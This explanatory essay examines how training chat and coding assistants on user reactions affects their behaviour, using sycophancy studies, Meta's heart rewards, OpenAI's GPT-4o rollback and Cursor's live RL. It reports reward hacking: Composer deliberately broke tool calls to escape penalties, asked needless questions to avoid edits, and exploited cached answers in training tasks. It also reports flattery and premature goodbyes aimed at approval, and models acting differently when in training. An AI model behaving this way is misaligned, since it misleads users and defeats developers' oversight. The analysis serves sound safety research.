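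After their conversations, people in the sycophantic group felt more understood than those in the other two chatbot groups. They also felt better, found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations.

The broader outcomes didn't follow the ratings. The next table shows the differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.2 is small.

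| Outcome over the three weeks | Difference from the neutral group |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08, not significant |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01, not significant |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03, not significant |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | −0.20, significant |

Satisfaction with social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group. Participants in the sycophantic group were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from the chatbot as from close friends and family, and the gap was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group.

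This is the most direct evidence that session ratings can favour a strategy without any later gain in users' lives. It is much weaker evidence of serious harm, because the loss of satisfaction was self-reported, less than a fifth of a point, and on a measure the researchers had planned as exploratory. A plausible explanation for the loss is that friends may have seemed less satisfying because the chatbot made people feel almost as understood as other people did. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot, but in the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13.

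Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people talk to all three chatbots, without labels, and choose one to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. People who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely to cite objective advice. A shared model trained on these choices would become more sycophantic, even though nearly half the participants chose one of the other chatbots.

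People's ratings can also conflict with their choices. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), the psychologists Daryl Cameron and Joshua Wenger describe people who rated empathetic responses from AI more highly than those from humans, but still preferred to receive empathy from a human. A system trained on the ratings would miss that preference.

Studies of loneliness show a similar difference between immediate and later effects. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes a study that assigned students to text with an unfamiliar first-year student, write a one-sentence journal entry, or chat with "Sam", a chatbot designed to validate their feelings like a caring friend, each day. Students completed a standard loneliness scale at the start and again on day 15, and texting with a stranger reduced loneliness more than chatting with Sam. One of the researchers, Li,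 told 404 Media that people do feel better immediately after talking to an AI, but that making someone momentarily happy "is not that hard".

Longer studies provide weaker evidence about cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, for about a year. Sustained companionship with the chatbots predicted less interaction with other people, which in turn predicted lower well-being. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey. Participants also chose how much to use the chatbots, so those whose lives were getting worse may have used them more.

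*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a four-week randomised study by Fang and colleagues in which the assigned conditions had no significant effect. However, people who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. A product that treats heavy use as a sign of success could therefore wrongly count some of its loneliest users as satisfied.

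### What a profile adds before any learning

Information about a user in the prompt can be enough to make an assistant more agreeable to that person, even if it doesn't learn from their reactions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this with SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages, each written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular synthetic persona. They tested 14 models on each message with different material placed before it. The next table shows how much this material changed the rate of inappropriate agreement.

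| Material before the user's message | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Matching one-paragraph profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with the same persona | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation involving a persona, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different persona | Little change |
| Long technical conversation alone | −1.45 |

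The profile had an effect only when it fit the person, and the effect was weaker when a long conversation came between the profile and the message. Personal conversation raised agreement even when the conversation came from a different persona, perhaps because it made the exchange more social.

Every model became more agreeable when given a matching profile, but the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Personalisation therefore need not make a model much more agreeable. The personas were synthetic and the researchers designed the messages to elicit agreement, so the figures measure how sensitive models are to profiles, not how often they flatter real users.

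Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models using real conversation histories. For two weeks, 38 American college students took their ordinary questions to a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini, averaging 90 questions each. The researchers then gave five models either a student's conversation history or a memory profile based on it, and asked them for personal advice. As in an earlier test based on Reddit dilemmas, they measured how often the models avoided saying that the user had done anything wrong.

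Memory profiles raised this kind of agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini. In Llama 4 Scout, the profiles made no significant difference, but agreement rose by 25% with the conversation histories and by 15% even with synthetic conversations unrelated to the user. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either histories or profiles.

Profiles may increase agreement more than full histories because they condense remarks into a short description of the person. In a long history, the same remarks are scattered among questions about homework and recipes. SycoDrift's profiles had a weaker effect after a long conversation, which fits this explanation, but neither study tested it directly.

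Jain and colleagues also found that models tailored political explanations to the students' views only when the models could infer those views. Students judged that GPT 4.1 Mini had understood their politics at least somewhat accurately in 71% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 4 in 45%. When a model inferred a student's views accurately, its explanations moved towards them by about 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale. An explanation can start from someone's values and still be fair, so this tailoring isn't always a fault.

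A model can move towards the user's position even while arguing against it. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial topics. They either read a fixed statement or debated an opinionated chatbot, which in one version also knew their background and attitudes. People's opinions barely changed, but the chatbot's position moved substantially towards theirs. Personalisation increased both shifts, and personal stories were the part of a conversation most likely to move either side.

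These changes happened without any update to the model's weights, but they affect what the model can learn from a later update. If a profile raised inappropriate agreement from 5% to 12%, the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues implies that the same reward for agreeing would initially increase inappropriate agreement about twice as fast as it would without the profile.

### When warmth and agreement help

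Agreement is often the right response. A person who has correctly decided to leave an abusive partner needs support, and an assistant that argues against leaving could do harm. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues used counts a strong challenge to a valid claim as inappropriate pushback. Penalizing all agreement would reward such pushback.

Emotional support can also matter more to someone than new information. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 391 people discuss a personal situation, those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its emotional support 0.54 standard deviations higher than those who used the neutral one. The two groups' ratings of the information they received did not differ significantly. Emotional support from a chatbot could be valuable for someone with no one else to talk to, even if it adds little for someone with close friends. In the online discussions studied in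 *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), one person described improvements in a woman's mental health and life after ChatGPT had validated her. About 9% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, including that it reinforced bad decisions. Such reports show that people's experiences vary, but not how often validation helps.

A reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the reply separately from its verdict. A warm, human-like tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship, whereas affirmation had a large effect on both. A tutor can therefore be kind about a flawed proof and still point out the flaw. However, an earlier study by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues,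 found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

Warmth can also make disagreement more effective. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 Americans discussed their firmest political positions with a chatbot that challenged them. One version was blunt, a second hedged and acknowledged the person's view, and a third did the same as the second but also paraphrased and asked questions. People who talked to the third version ended with less extreme opinions, less hostility towards those who disagreed with them and more intellectual humility.

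## Chat assistants trained on user reactions: Meta AI and ChatGPT

Meta and OpenAI have both trained widely used chat assistants on users' reactions and described the results. Meta compared three versions of its assistant in a randomised test, so it could measure the effect of training on heart reactions. OpenAI published an account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days. The ChatGPT failure was more serious, but OpenAI's account is much weaker evidence of the cause than Meta's test.

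### Mixing hearts with other rewards

Han and colleagues trained Meta's heart predictor, a reward model, on a million of the assistant's responses, each labelled with whether the user had put a heart on it. Because hearts are rare, they raised the share of responses with hearts in the training data from about 0.1% to 10%. Given two later responses, one with a heart and one without, the trained model scored the one with the heart higher about 85% of the time. It was poor at telling accurate answers from inaccurate ones, so they expected it to improve only the assistant's tone and style.

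They also trained the assistant with two other reward models, which had learned from expert annotators' judgements of helpfulness and safety. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3. The weight on hearts was 0 in the baseline version, 0.1 in a moderate version and 0.3 in an aggressive one.

The weights determine how much of one reward the assistant can give up to gain another. Suppose helpfulness has a weight of 0.7, and a gushing answer scores 0.1 lower than a plain one on helpfulness and 0.5 higher on hearts. The gushing answer's weighted total is 0.02 lower than the plain one's if hearts have a weight of 0.1 (−0.07 + 0.05), but 0.08 higher if they have a weight of 0.3 (−0.07 + 0.15). Raising the weight on hearts could therefore make training encourage gushing answers instead of discouraging them, even if users' tastes hadn't changed.

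Each of Meta's three reward models scored answers to its own set of prompts, so the rewards were not added into a single score for each answer. The helpfulness prompts were mostly instructions and reasoning problems, the safety prompts were attempts to provoke harmful answers, and the heart prompts came from real users. The three rewards competed because they all trained the same model, but nothing directly penalised an unhelpful answer to a heart prompt if it was likely to get a heart.

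### What Meta's test found

Meta then ran an A/B test, which assigns users at random to versions of a product and compares the results. Each version answered at least a million prompts. In the table, the change in hearts comes from live users, while the helpfulness and safety figures come from fixed sets of test prompts.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
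| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The aggressive version's 28% rise is about 280 extra hearts per million prompts. Its 95% interval runs from 19% to 37%, so the effect is clear. The moderate version's interval runs from 0.7% to 19% and is probably too narrow. Han and colleagues assigned users to versions but calculated the uncertainty as if every prompt were independent. Because some people give many hearts and others give none, the totals are noisier than this calculation assumes. If the true variance were a fifth higher, the moderate result would no longer be significant at the 5% level, while the aggressive result would remain significant even if the variance were almost nine times as high.

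The paper describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. These percentages mean little because only differences between scores matter in the Bradley-Terry model. If every pair of answers differed by the average gap, which is 0.25 for the aggressive version, annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time and to the moderate version's 52% of the time. The loss is modest, but it doesn't fit well with the paper's summary, which reports the 28% rise alongside "maintaining helpfulness and safety".

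Both versions trained on hearts also gave unsafe answers to slightly more of the adversarial prompts. The moderate version refused fewer acceptable requests, as expected from a reward that penalises refusals. But the aggressive version refused them almost as often as the baseline, so part of this pattern may be chance. Han's team tried to filter out hearts data that punished proper refusals, but this barely helped, and they relied on the safety reward to offset the bias. Peng and colleagues had more success with WildChat when they corrected the misleading labels, so better cleaning might have helped Meta too.

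The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while the length of the answers hardly changed. In one example, a user is having a bad day, and the baseline answer ends by asking what is on their mind. The answer with the higher predicted chance of a heart leaves out that question, adds that tough times are temporary and offers a list of resources. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. A tutor trained this way would probably ask students fewer questions about their own attempts, even if those questions helped them learn.

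The goodbyes came from a misleading correlation. People often put a heart on the last message of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. The assistant then began saying goodbye to people who hadn't finished. It greeted one user by saying how nice it had been to chat, and it answered each of another user's gibberish messages with another goodbye. Han and colleagues saw such repetition only in the aggressive version, although "bye" became nearly three times as common in the moderate one.

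Goodbyes can explain very little of the 28% rise in hearts. Even if adding "bye" doubled a message's chance of getting a heart, the increase in responses containing it, from 0.72% to 2.8%, would raise the heart rate by only about 2%. Most of the rise must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. The tone is harder to judge, because a cheerful answer may be a real improvement, and nobody can tell from reading it whether it is a trick.

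As a remedy, Han's team suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also has a high helpfulness score. The model would then get credit for a goodbye only when the user expected the conversation to end. In the experiment, they limited the problem by comparing different weights, and they consider the moderate version a healthy balance.

Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, but the exact ranking is uncertain. If the ten main types of conversation were equally common, each would have only about 100 hearts in the baseline version, and the margin of error on each type's change would be about 30 percentage points. The general pattern is still credible because the hearts in the training data came largely from similar conversations. The pattern is also a reason for caution, because people talking about relationships can like affirmation whether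 or not it helps them.

### Why return visits don't establish benefit

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they were associated with return visits. If a user's share of messages with hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active 8 to 14 days later were 8% higher. For the same difference in thumbs up, the odds were 5% higher, and for thumbs down they were 7% lower. The analysis adjusted for the number of first-day prompts and image requests, among other things.

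This correlation doesn't show that hearts, or answers that attract them, make people return. Someone who likes the idea of an AI companion may give more hearts and come back more often whatever the answers are like. Adjusting for first-day activity removes only some of these differences between users.

The aggressive version raised the rate of heart reactions by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the link between hearts and returning were causal, with each 10-point increase raising the odds of returning by 8%, this change would raise them by about 0.02%, which is far too little to matter. The A/B test could have measured return visits directly, but Han's team report only the change in hearts.

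Return visits would measure engagement. A student may come back every evening because the tutor explains things well or because it does her homework, and a count of active users doesn't distinguish between the two reasons. The goodbye problem shows that hearts don't track engagement closely, since the assistant got them partly by ending conversations early.

Han's team also propose using the heart predictor to screen new versions before release. Across ten earlier versions that Meta hadn't trained directly on hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the live change in hearts. For the two versions trained on hearts, the predicted score rose by 18% and 33%, while live hearts rose by 10% and 28%. Both predictions were too high, as expected from over-optimisation, but the gaps are within the margin of error.

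A screen like this can catch a version that users will like less, but it would also reject one that they like less because it corrects them more. Han's team therefore recommend separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. OpenAI also ran other checks alongside its user tests, but none measured flattery.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company knew that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24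 hours.

OpenAI trains its updates on several rewards, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, follow the company's rules, and appeal to users. This update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other changes included some meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI had tested the changes separately, and each had looked beneficial.

OpenAI knew directly what it had changed, how the tests had turned out and that the model had become more sycophantic, but the cause is less certain. It believes that the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data probably amplified the shift. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI was more definite and blamed too much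 focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI would have had to retrain the model with one change removed at a time to separate the causes, and it published no such comparison. Its explanation is still plausible. Suppose flattering answers score 0.03 below candid ones in the overall reward, and two changes each narrow the gap by 0.02. Tests of either change alone would still show candid answers 0.01 ahead, but both changes together would put flattering answers 0.01 ahead.

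OpenAI had also used reactions to train GPT-4o before it added the thumbs reward, which makes it harder to blame that reward alone. In the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported on the company's reliance on such signals. According to extracts posted by ziyunli, ChatGPT asked users to choose between two responses millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of those choices. People involved in the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

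According to the extracts, pre-release versions trained heavily on user signals also improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning. This fits Meta's experience that training on reactions mainly makes a model more likeable. Because GPT-4o was popular, engineers kept relying on the same signals in later updates, although some staff had warned that overusing them could make the model unsafe.

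### Why the launch tests approved the update

Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers and patterns of use, and these users seemed to like the new model. But OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs up, so if that training taught it to flatter, the flattery would also raise its ratings in the A/B test.

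Passing a test is good evidence that a model doesn't have a problem only if models with the problem usually fail. Suppose one update in five is sycophantic, and that 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of sound ones do well in the A/B test. An update that does well then has a 22% chance of being sycophantic, up slightly from 20% before the test. If only 20% of sycophantic updates and 90% of sound ones passed a dedicated sycophancy test, an update that passed would have about a 5% chance of being sycophantic.

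OpenAI's other evaluations missed the sycophancy because none of them tracked it. They covered mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness, and the safety tests that could block a launch focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The company was researching emotional reliance but hadn't yet added it to its launch checks.

The only warning came from expert testers, some of whom felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. They didn't name sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the metrics and launched the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

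The testers were right this time, but OpenAI hasn't said how often they have similar doubts about updates that turn out well. If they usually do, blocking every launch that raises doubts would also block many good updates. The company promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It also promised sycophancy tests before launch and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers.

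OpenAI monitored user feedback among other signals after the launch, so users' reactions helped reveal the update's problems as well as get it approved. The company doesn't say which feedback mattered most. Written complaints may have been more useful than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because they can explain what is wrong. Having far more users than before the launch may also have helped.

OpenAI already had a written policy against this behaviour. Fortune pointed out at the time that OpenAI's Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, said that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". The rule didn't prevent the problem because training rewarded flattery and no launch test checked whether the model followed the rule.

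Some users still became attached to GPT-4o. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to retire the model on 13 February 2026, after public pressure from users had kept it available once before. About 0.1% of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still used it every day, and some protested that the newer GPT-5.2 was colder. The withdrawn update had lasted only a few days, so it can't fully explain this attachment. The earlier reversal also shows that users can shape an assistant through public pressure, even if their reactions aren't used as a reward in training.

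### What the companies now say about engagement

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) said that the company cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had done what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

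OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and treats this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits are a better measure than time spent, because someone who gets a quick answer and leaves can still count as a success. But affirmation also made people more inclined to return in experiments by Cheng and colleagues. A reward for long-term satisfaction would discourage flattery only if people eventually came to dislike being flattered.

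OpenAI still planned to use user signals in December 2025, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for "better use" of them in a memo obtained by the Wall Street Journal, according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*. Futurism takes this as a push for engagement even if that means more sycophancy, but "better use" could also mean filtering reactions or giving more weight to later ones.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise to be more open about updates. In its release notes, it announced in January 2026 that it had changed the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational, and in May that GPT-5.5 Instant would write more naturally and give fewer overlong answers. Before the rollback, users would have had less warning of such changes. But OpenAI had also promised to explain the known limitations of its updates, and neither entry does.

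The January notes also mention settings that let users choose a style and adjust warmth and emoji use. With these settings, the assistant doesn't have to guess someone's preferences from rare reactions. In the FABLE experiment, stated preferences helped far more than a few reactions did. But flattery still appeals to people when they can choose, as Ibrahim and colleagues found when they let people pick a chatbot.

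In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, which it introduces in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. New guidance also covers the use of past chats and memories, which matters because personal profiles made models agree more in the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

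*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from the new Spec on the conflict between approval and benefit. In it, OpenAI objects to a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and to one that privately decides what a person really wants. The model should point out facts or consequences the user may have missed and leave the decision to the user. For instance, it can help someone think again before sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction that they will regret it as their decision.

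This is a sensible compromise between following every impulse and overruling people for their own good. It is hard to turn into a reward, because a thumbs up doesn't show whether the user had thought about the consequences. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on hard cases.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, sets a similar standard. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith write that Claude should avoid sycophancy and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in a person's genuine interest. They want Claude to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship adds value to their lives. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, it can give that support while showing that it cares about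 them having other sources of help.

On their account, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, but someone who has said they want to improve their skills probably does. In the tutoring example, a student checking finished work and a student preparing for an exam could both give a thumbs up to the same full solution, even though it might be right only for the first.

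### What the companies' models do

Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend, so evidence of progress has to come from measuring how the models behave. According to Constantin, OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the new Spec and that it is testing new training methods. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar warning about Claude.

Anthropic published one such measurement in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance*, which Willison quotes in a blog post from May 2026. The study found sycophantic behaviour in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Anthropic described these two subjects as exceptions. The figures don't show that user reactions caused the sycophancy. They also don't show whether the constitution reduced it, which would require a comparison with models trained without the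 constitution.

Relationships are a sensitive area at all three companies. Meta's training on heart reactions had some of its largest effects in relationship support, and OpenAI said one of its biggest lessons was how many people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. In these conversations, the user usually gives the only account of what happened, and there is seldom a correct answer to check the advice against, so a pleased reaction is easy to get and it is hard to tell whether the advice deserved it.

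Outside tests give some reason for optimism about newer models. Jain and colleagues tested five models, and GPT 5.1 was the only one that personal context didn't make significantly more agreeable. But GPT 5.1 differs from the older GPT 4.1 Mini in many ways besides the use of feedback, so the improvement can't be credited to any change OpenAI made after the rollback.

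## A coding assistant retrained every few hours: Cursor

Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, has trained its models on user reactions several times a day, whereas Meta and OpenAI did so for individual releases of their assistants. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) describes how the company trained Tab, the editor's autocomplete model, in 2025. In 2026 it applied a similar method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*). Cursor staff wrote both reports about their own product, so the failures they report are stronger evidence than the improvements.

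### When Tab should show nothing

Whenever a developer types a character or moves the cursor, Cursor's Tab model predicts the next edit and can show it as a suggestion, which the developer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Unwanted suggestions are distracting, so the system has to learn when to show nothing. In 2022, the rival product GitHub Copilot used a separate filter that scored each suggestion on 11 features, such as the programming language, and hid those scoring below 15%. Cursor instead trained the Tab model itself to avoid unwanted suggestions, in order to use what the model had already learned about code.

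Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the chance of acceptance is at least 25%. In the simplified example that Jackson and colleagues give, the reward is +0.75 if the developer accepts the suggestion, −0.25 if the developer rejects it and 0 if Tab shows nothing. With a chance of acceptance p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is positive only when p is above 25%. For any other threshold t, the rewards would be 1 − t and −t. A threshold of 25% treats one accepted suggestion as worth three rejected ones, and Cursor has to choose that ratio because users' reactions can't supply it. The actual reward also takes account of a suggestion's size. Otherwise Tab would hide a suggestion that saves ten minutes but has a 20% chance of acceptance, and show a closing bracket that saves one keystroke.

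A policy gradient method uses these rewards to update the model. The model chooses partly at random, and training makes a choice more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one. Suppose Tab shows a suggestion half the time in some situation, and developers accept it 40% of the time. The push on the log-odds of showing it is the reward times the probability of showing nothing, so an acceptance adds 0.375, a rejection subtracts 0.125, and showing nothing has no effect. The average push per request is 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.375 − 0.6 × 0.125) = +0.0375. If developers accepted only 10% of these suggestions, the average push would be −0.0375.

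Even when developers accept a suggestion 40% of the time, most of their reactions are rejections, which push the model the wrong way, so it needs many reactions for a reliable update. It also learns nothing about suggestions it doesn't show, so it would be slow to learn that developers wanted one it seldom showed.

The calculation averages over the current model's choices, so it needs reactions to that model's own suggestions (on-policy data). After each update, Cursor released the new version to users and collected fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours per step. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so at an even rate, each step would cover at least 25 million. Unlike messages from Meta's assistant, nearly every suggestion gets a reaction, because a developer who ignores it and keeps typing has in effect rejected it.

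The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. That works out to only about 1% more accepted suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main gain was fewer interruptions. If developers had previously accepted 30 suggestions in every 100, they would now accept about 30 in 79, and rejections would fall from 70 to 49. The report gives no margins of error, and an acceptance doesn't show whether the developer later had to repair the code.

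*A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source version of the method by an outside team, RLinf. The team didn't have enough users to train on, so it had a language model score completions from 0 to 10. A small model's average score rose from 4.53 to 6.90, above the 6.55 of a model about 20 times larger. Since a language model supplied both the rewards and the test scores, the result shows that the training can raise the scores a language model gives, but not that developers would accept more suggestions.

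### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer's main training takes place in simulated coding sessions. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the model attempts each problem several times and training favours the better attempts. A live user normally reacts to only one attempt. But developers are harder to simulate than computers, and Federico Cassano says in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that a model can sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and behaves differently in training than in production. Training on real sessions avoids both problems.

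Each live cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' responses into rewards, updates all the model's weights and tests the result. If it finds no significant regression, it deploys the new version and starts again. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. According to Jackson and colleagues, older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation, and the reward is noisy enough to require large batches even with on-policy data.

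The tests check the model without relying on users' latest reactions. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from Cursor engineers' sessions. Jain explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that it measures code quality and interaction behaviour as well as correctness. It could therefore catch a model that pleases users with worse code. OpenAI lacked this kind of check for flattery.

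However, frequent releases make small declines harder to catch. A loss of 0.2% per version might pass every test, but it would add up to 21% after 120 versions, or about a month at four a day. Comparing each version with a much older one as well as with its predecessor would reveal this drift.

### What the live test found

Cursor A/B tested the live training of Composer 1.5 among users of Auto, the setting in which the editor chooses the model.

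| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (time spent waiting) | −10.3% |

In *Continually improving our agent harness*, Heule and Katz describe how Cursor measures such outcomes. Cursor checks how much of the agent's code remains after fixed intervals and uses a language model to look for signs of dissatisfaction in users' replies. The agent probably failed if the user pastes in an error report, and probably succeeded if the user moves on to the next feature. These signs are easier to interpret than most follow-ups in ordinary chat.

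The improvements are modest, but they compare well with those from adding a tool that lets the agent search code by meaning. *Improving agent with semantic search*, by Heule, Jia and Jain, reports that the tool raised code retention by 0.3% overall and by 2.6% in codebases with at least 1,000 files. Removing it raised dissatisfied follow-ups by 2.2%. If Cursor measured these outcomes the same way both times, live training had a larger average effect on both.

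If 10% of responses had previously drawn a dissatisfied follow-up, a 3.13% reduction would mean about three fewer dissatisfied follow-ups per thousand responses. Detecting a difference that small takes about 140,000 responses per version, by the earlier sample-size formula. Cursor could easily collect that many, but it reports neither the sample size nor a margin of error. The reported outcomes are also probably close to what the reward measured, so they mainly confirm that training reached its target. Part of the drop in dissatisfaction may come from shorter waits instead of better code.

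Products with fewer users need to get more information from each reaction. *How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (2025) describes tests on more than 15,000 users of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. Combining users' ratings with a trained model's predictions of satisfaction made confidence intervals 40% narrower than in a standard A/B test. Getting the same precision from ratings alone would take about 2.8 times as much data.

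### Two ways to avoid a bad reward

Composer acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for actions such as reading a file or running a command. Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid calls. Composer then learned to make an invalid call deliberately on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples could never receive a negative reward.

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1. If Composer succeeds at a task 30% of the time, a real attempt earns −0.4 on average, so training makes real attempts less likely. The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so broken calls become more likely even though they never earn a reward. Cursor fixed the problem by including broken calls as negative examples.

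The other hack distorted one part of adapting to users, the choice between asking first and acting first. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to favour editing again. The editing rate fell, and would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend in its monitoring and changed the reward.

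An edit can be risky because the request is unclear or because the task is hard, but a clarifying question helps only when the request is unclear. If a good edit gets a reward of +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking has a higher expected reward whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of success, even if the user's answer would be useless. A better scheme would give the question the same reward as the edit that follows it, minus a penalty for the user's time, say 0.2.

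| Chance of success | Reward for editing at once | Reward for asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, rising to 80% with the answer | −0.2 | +0.4 |
| 40%, whatever the answer | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Composer would then ask only when the answer was likely to help. Cursor doesn't say how it changed its own reward. At Meta, training on hearts had the opposite effect and made the assistant ask fewer questions.

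In Tab, a reward of 0 for showing nothing is useful because the developer hasn't asked for a suggestion. Composer's users have asked for work, so a reward of 0 for avoiding it created a loophole. Cursor has since added tests of when an agent should ask or object and when it should trust a user who has confirmed a decision, according to AI Engineer's *Recursive Model Improvement* (2026), an account of a talk by Cursor's Lee Robinson. Robinson notes that users want different balances between the two, so no single rate of asking suits everyone.

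### Whether real users make cheating harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, because any step from data collection to the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that cheating is harder to sustain than in a simulation, where it just earns a higher score, because real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving. Developers can then treat each hack as a bug report and fix the flaw behind it.

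Cursor's own examples support this only in part. A broken tool call or a needless question can annoy a user immediately, but the hacks worked because the reward didn't count that annoyance. Unforgiving users help only if the reward counts their complaints or if someone who can change the reward hears them. Cursor caught the excessive questions by tracking how often Composer made edits, which measures the model's behaviour rather than users' reactions.

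AI developers can also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the model had to rebuild a deleted feature. Once, the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and another time it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found these workarounds with automated monitoring tools. Live training still has an advantage, because this kind of cheating requires an answer hidden somewhere in the task, and a user's request for a new feature usually has none.

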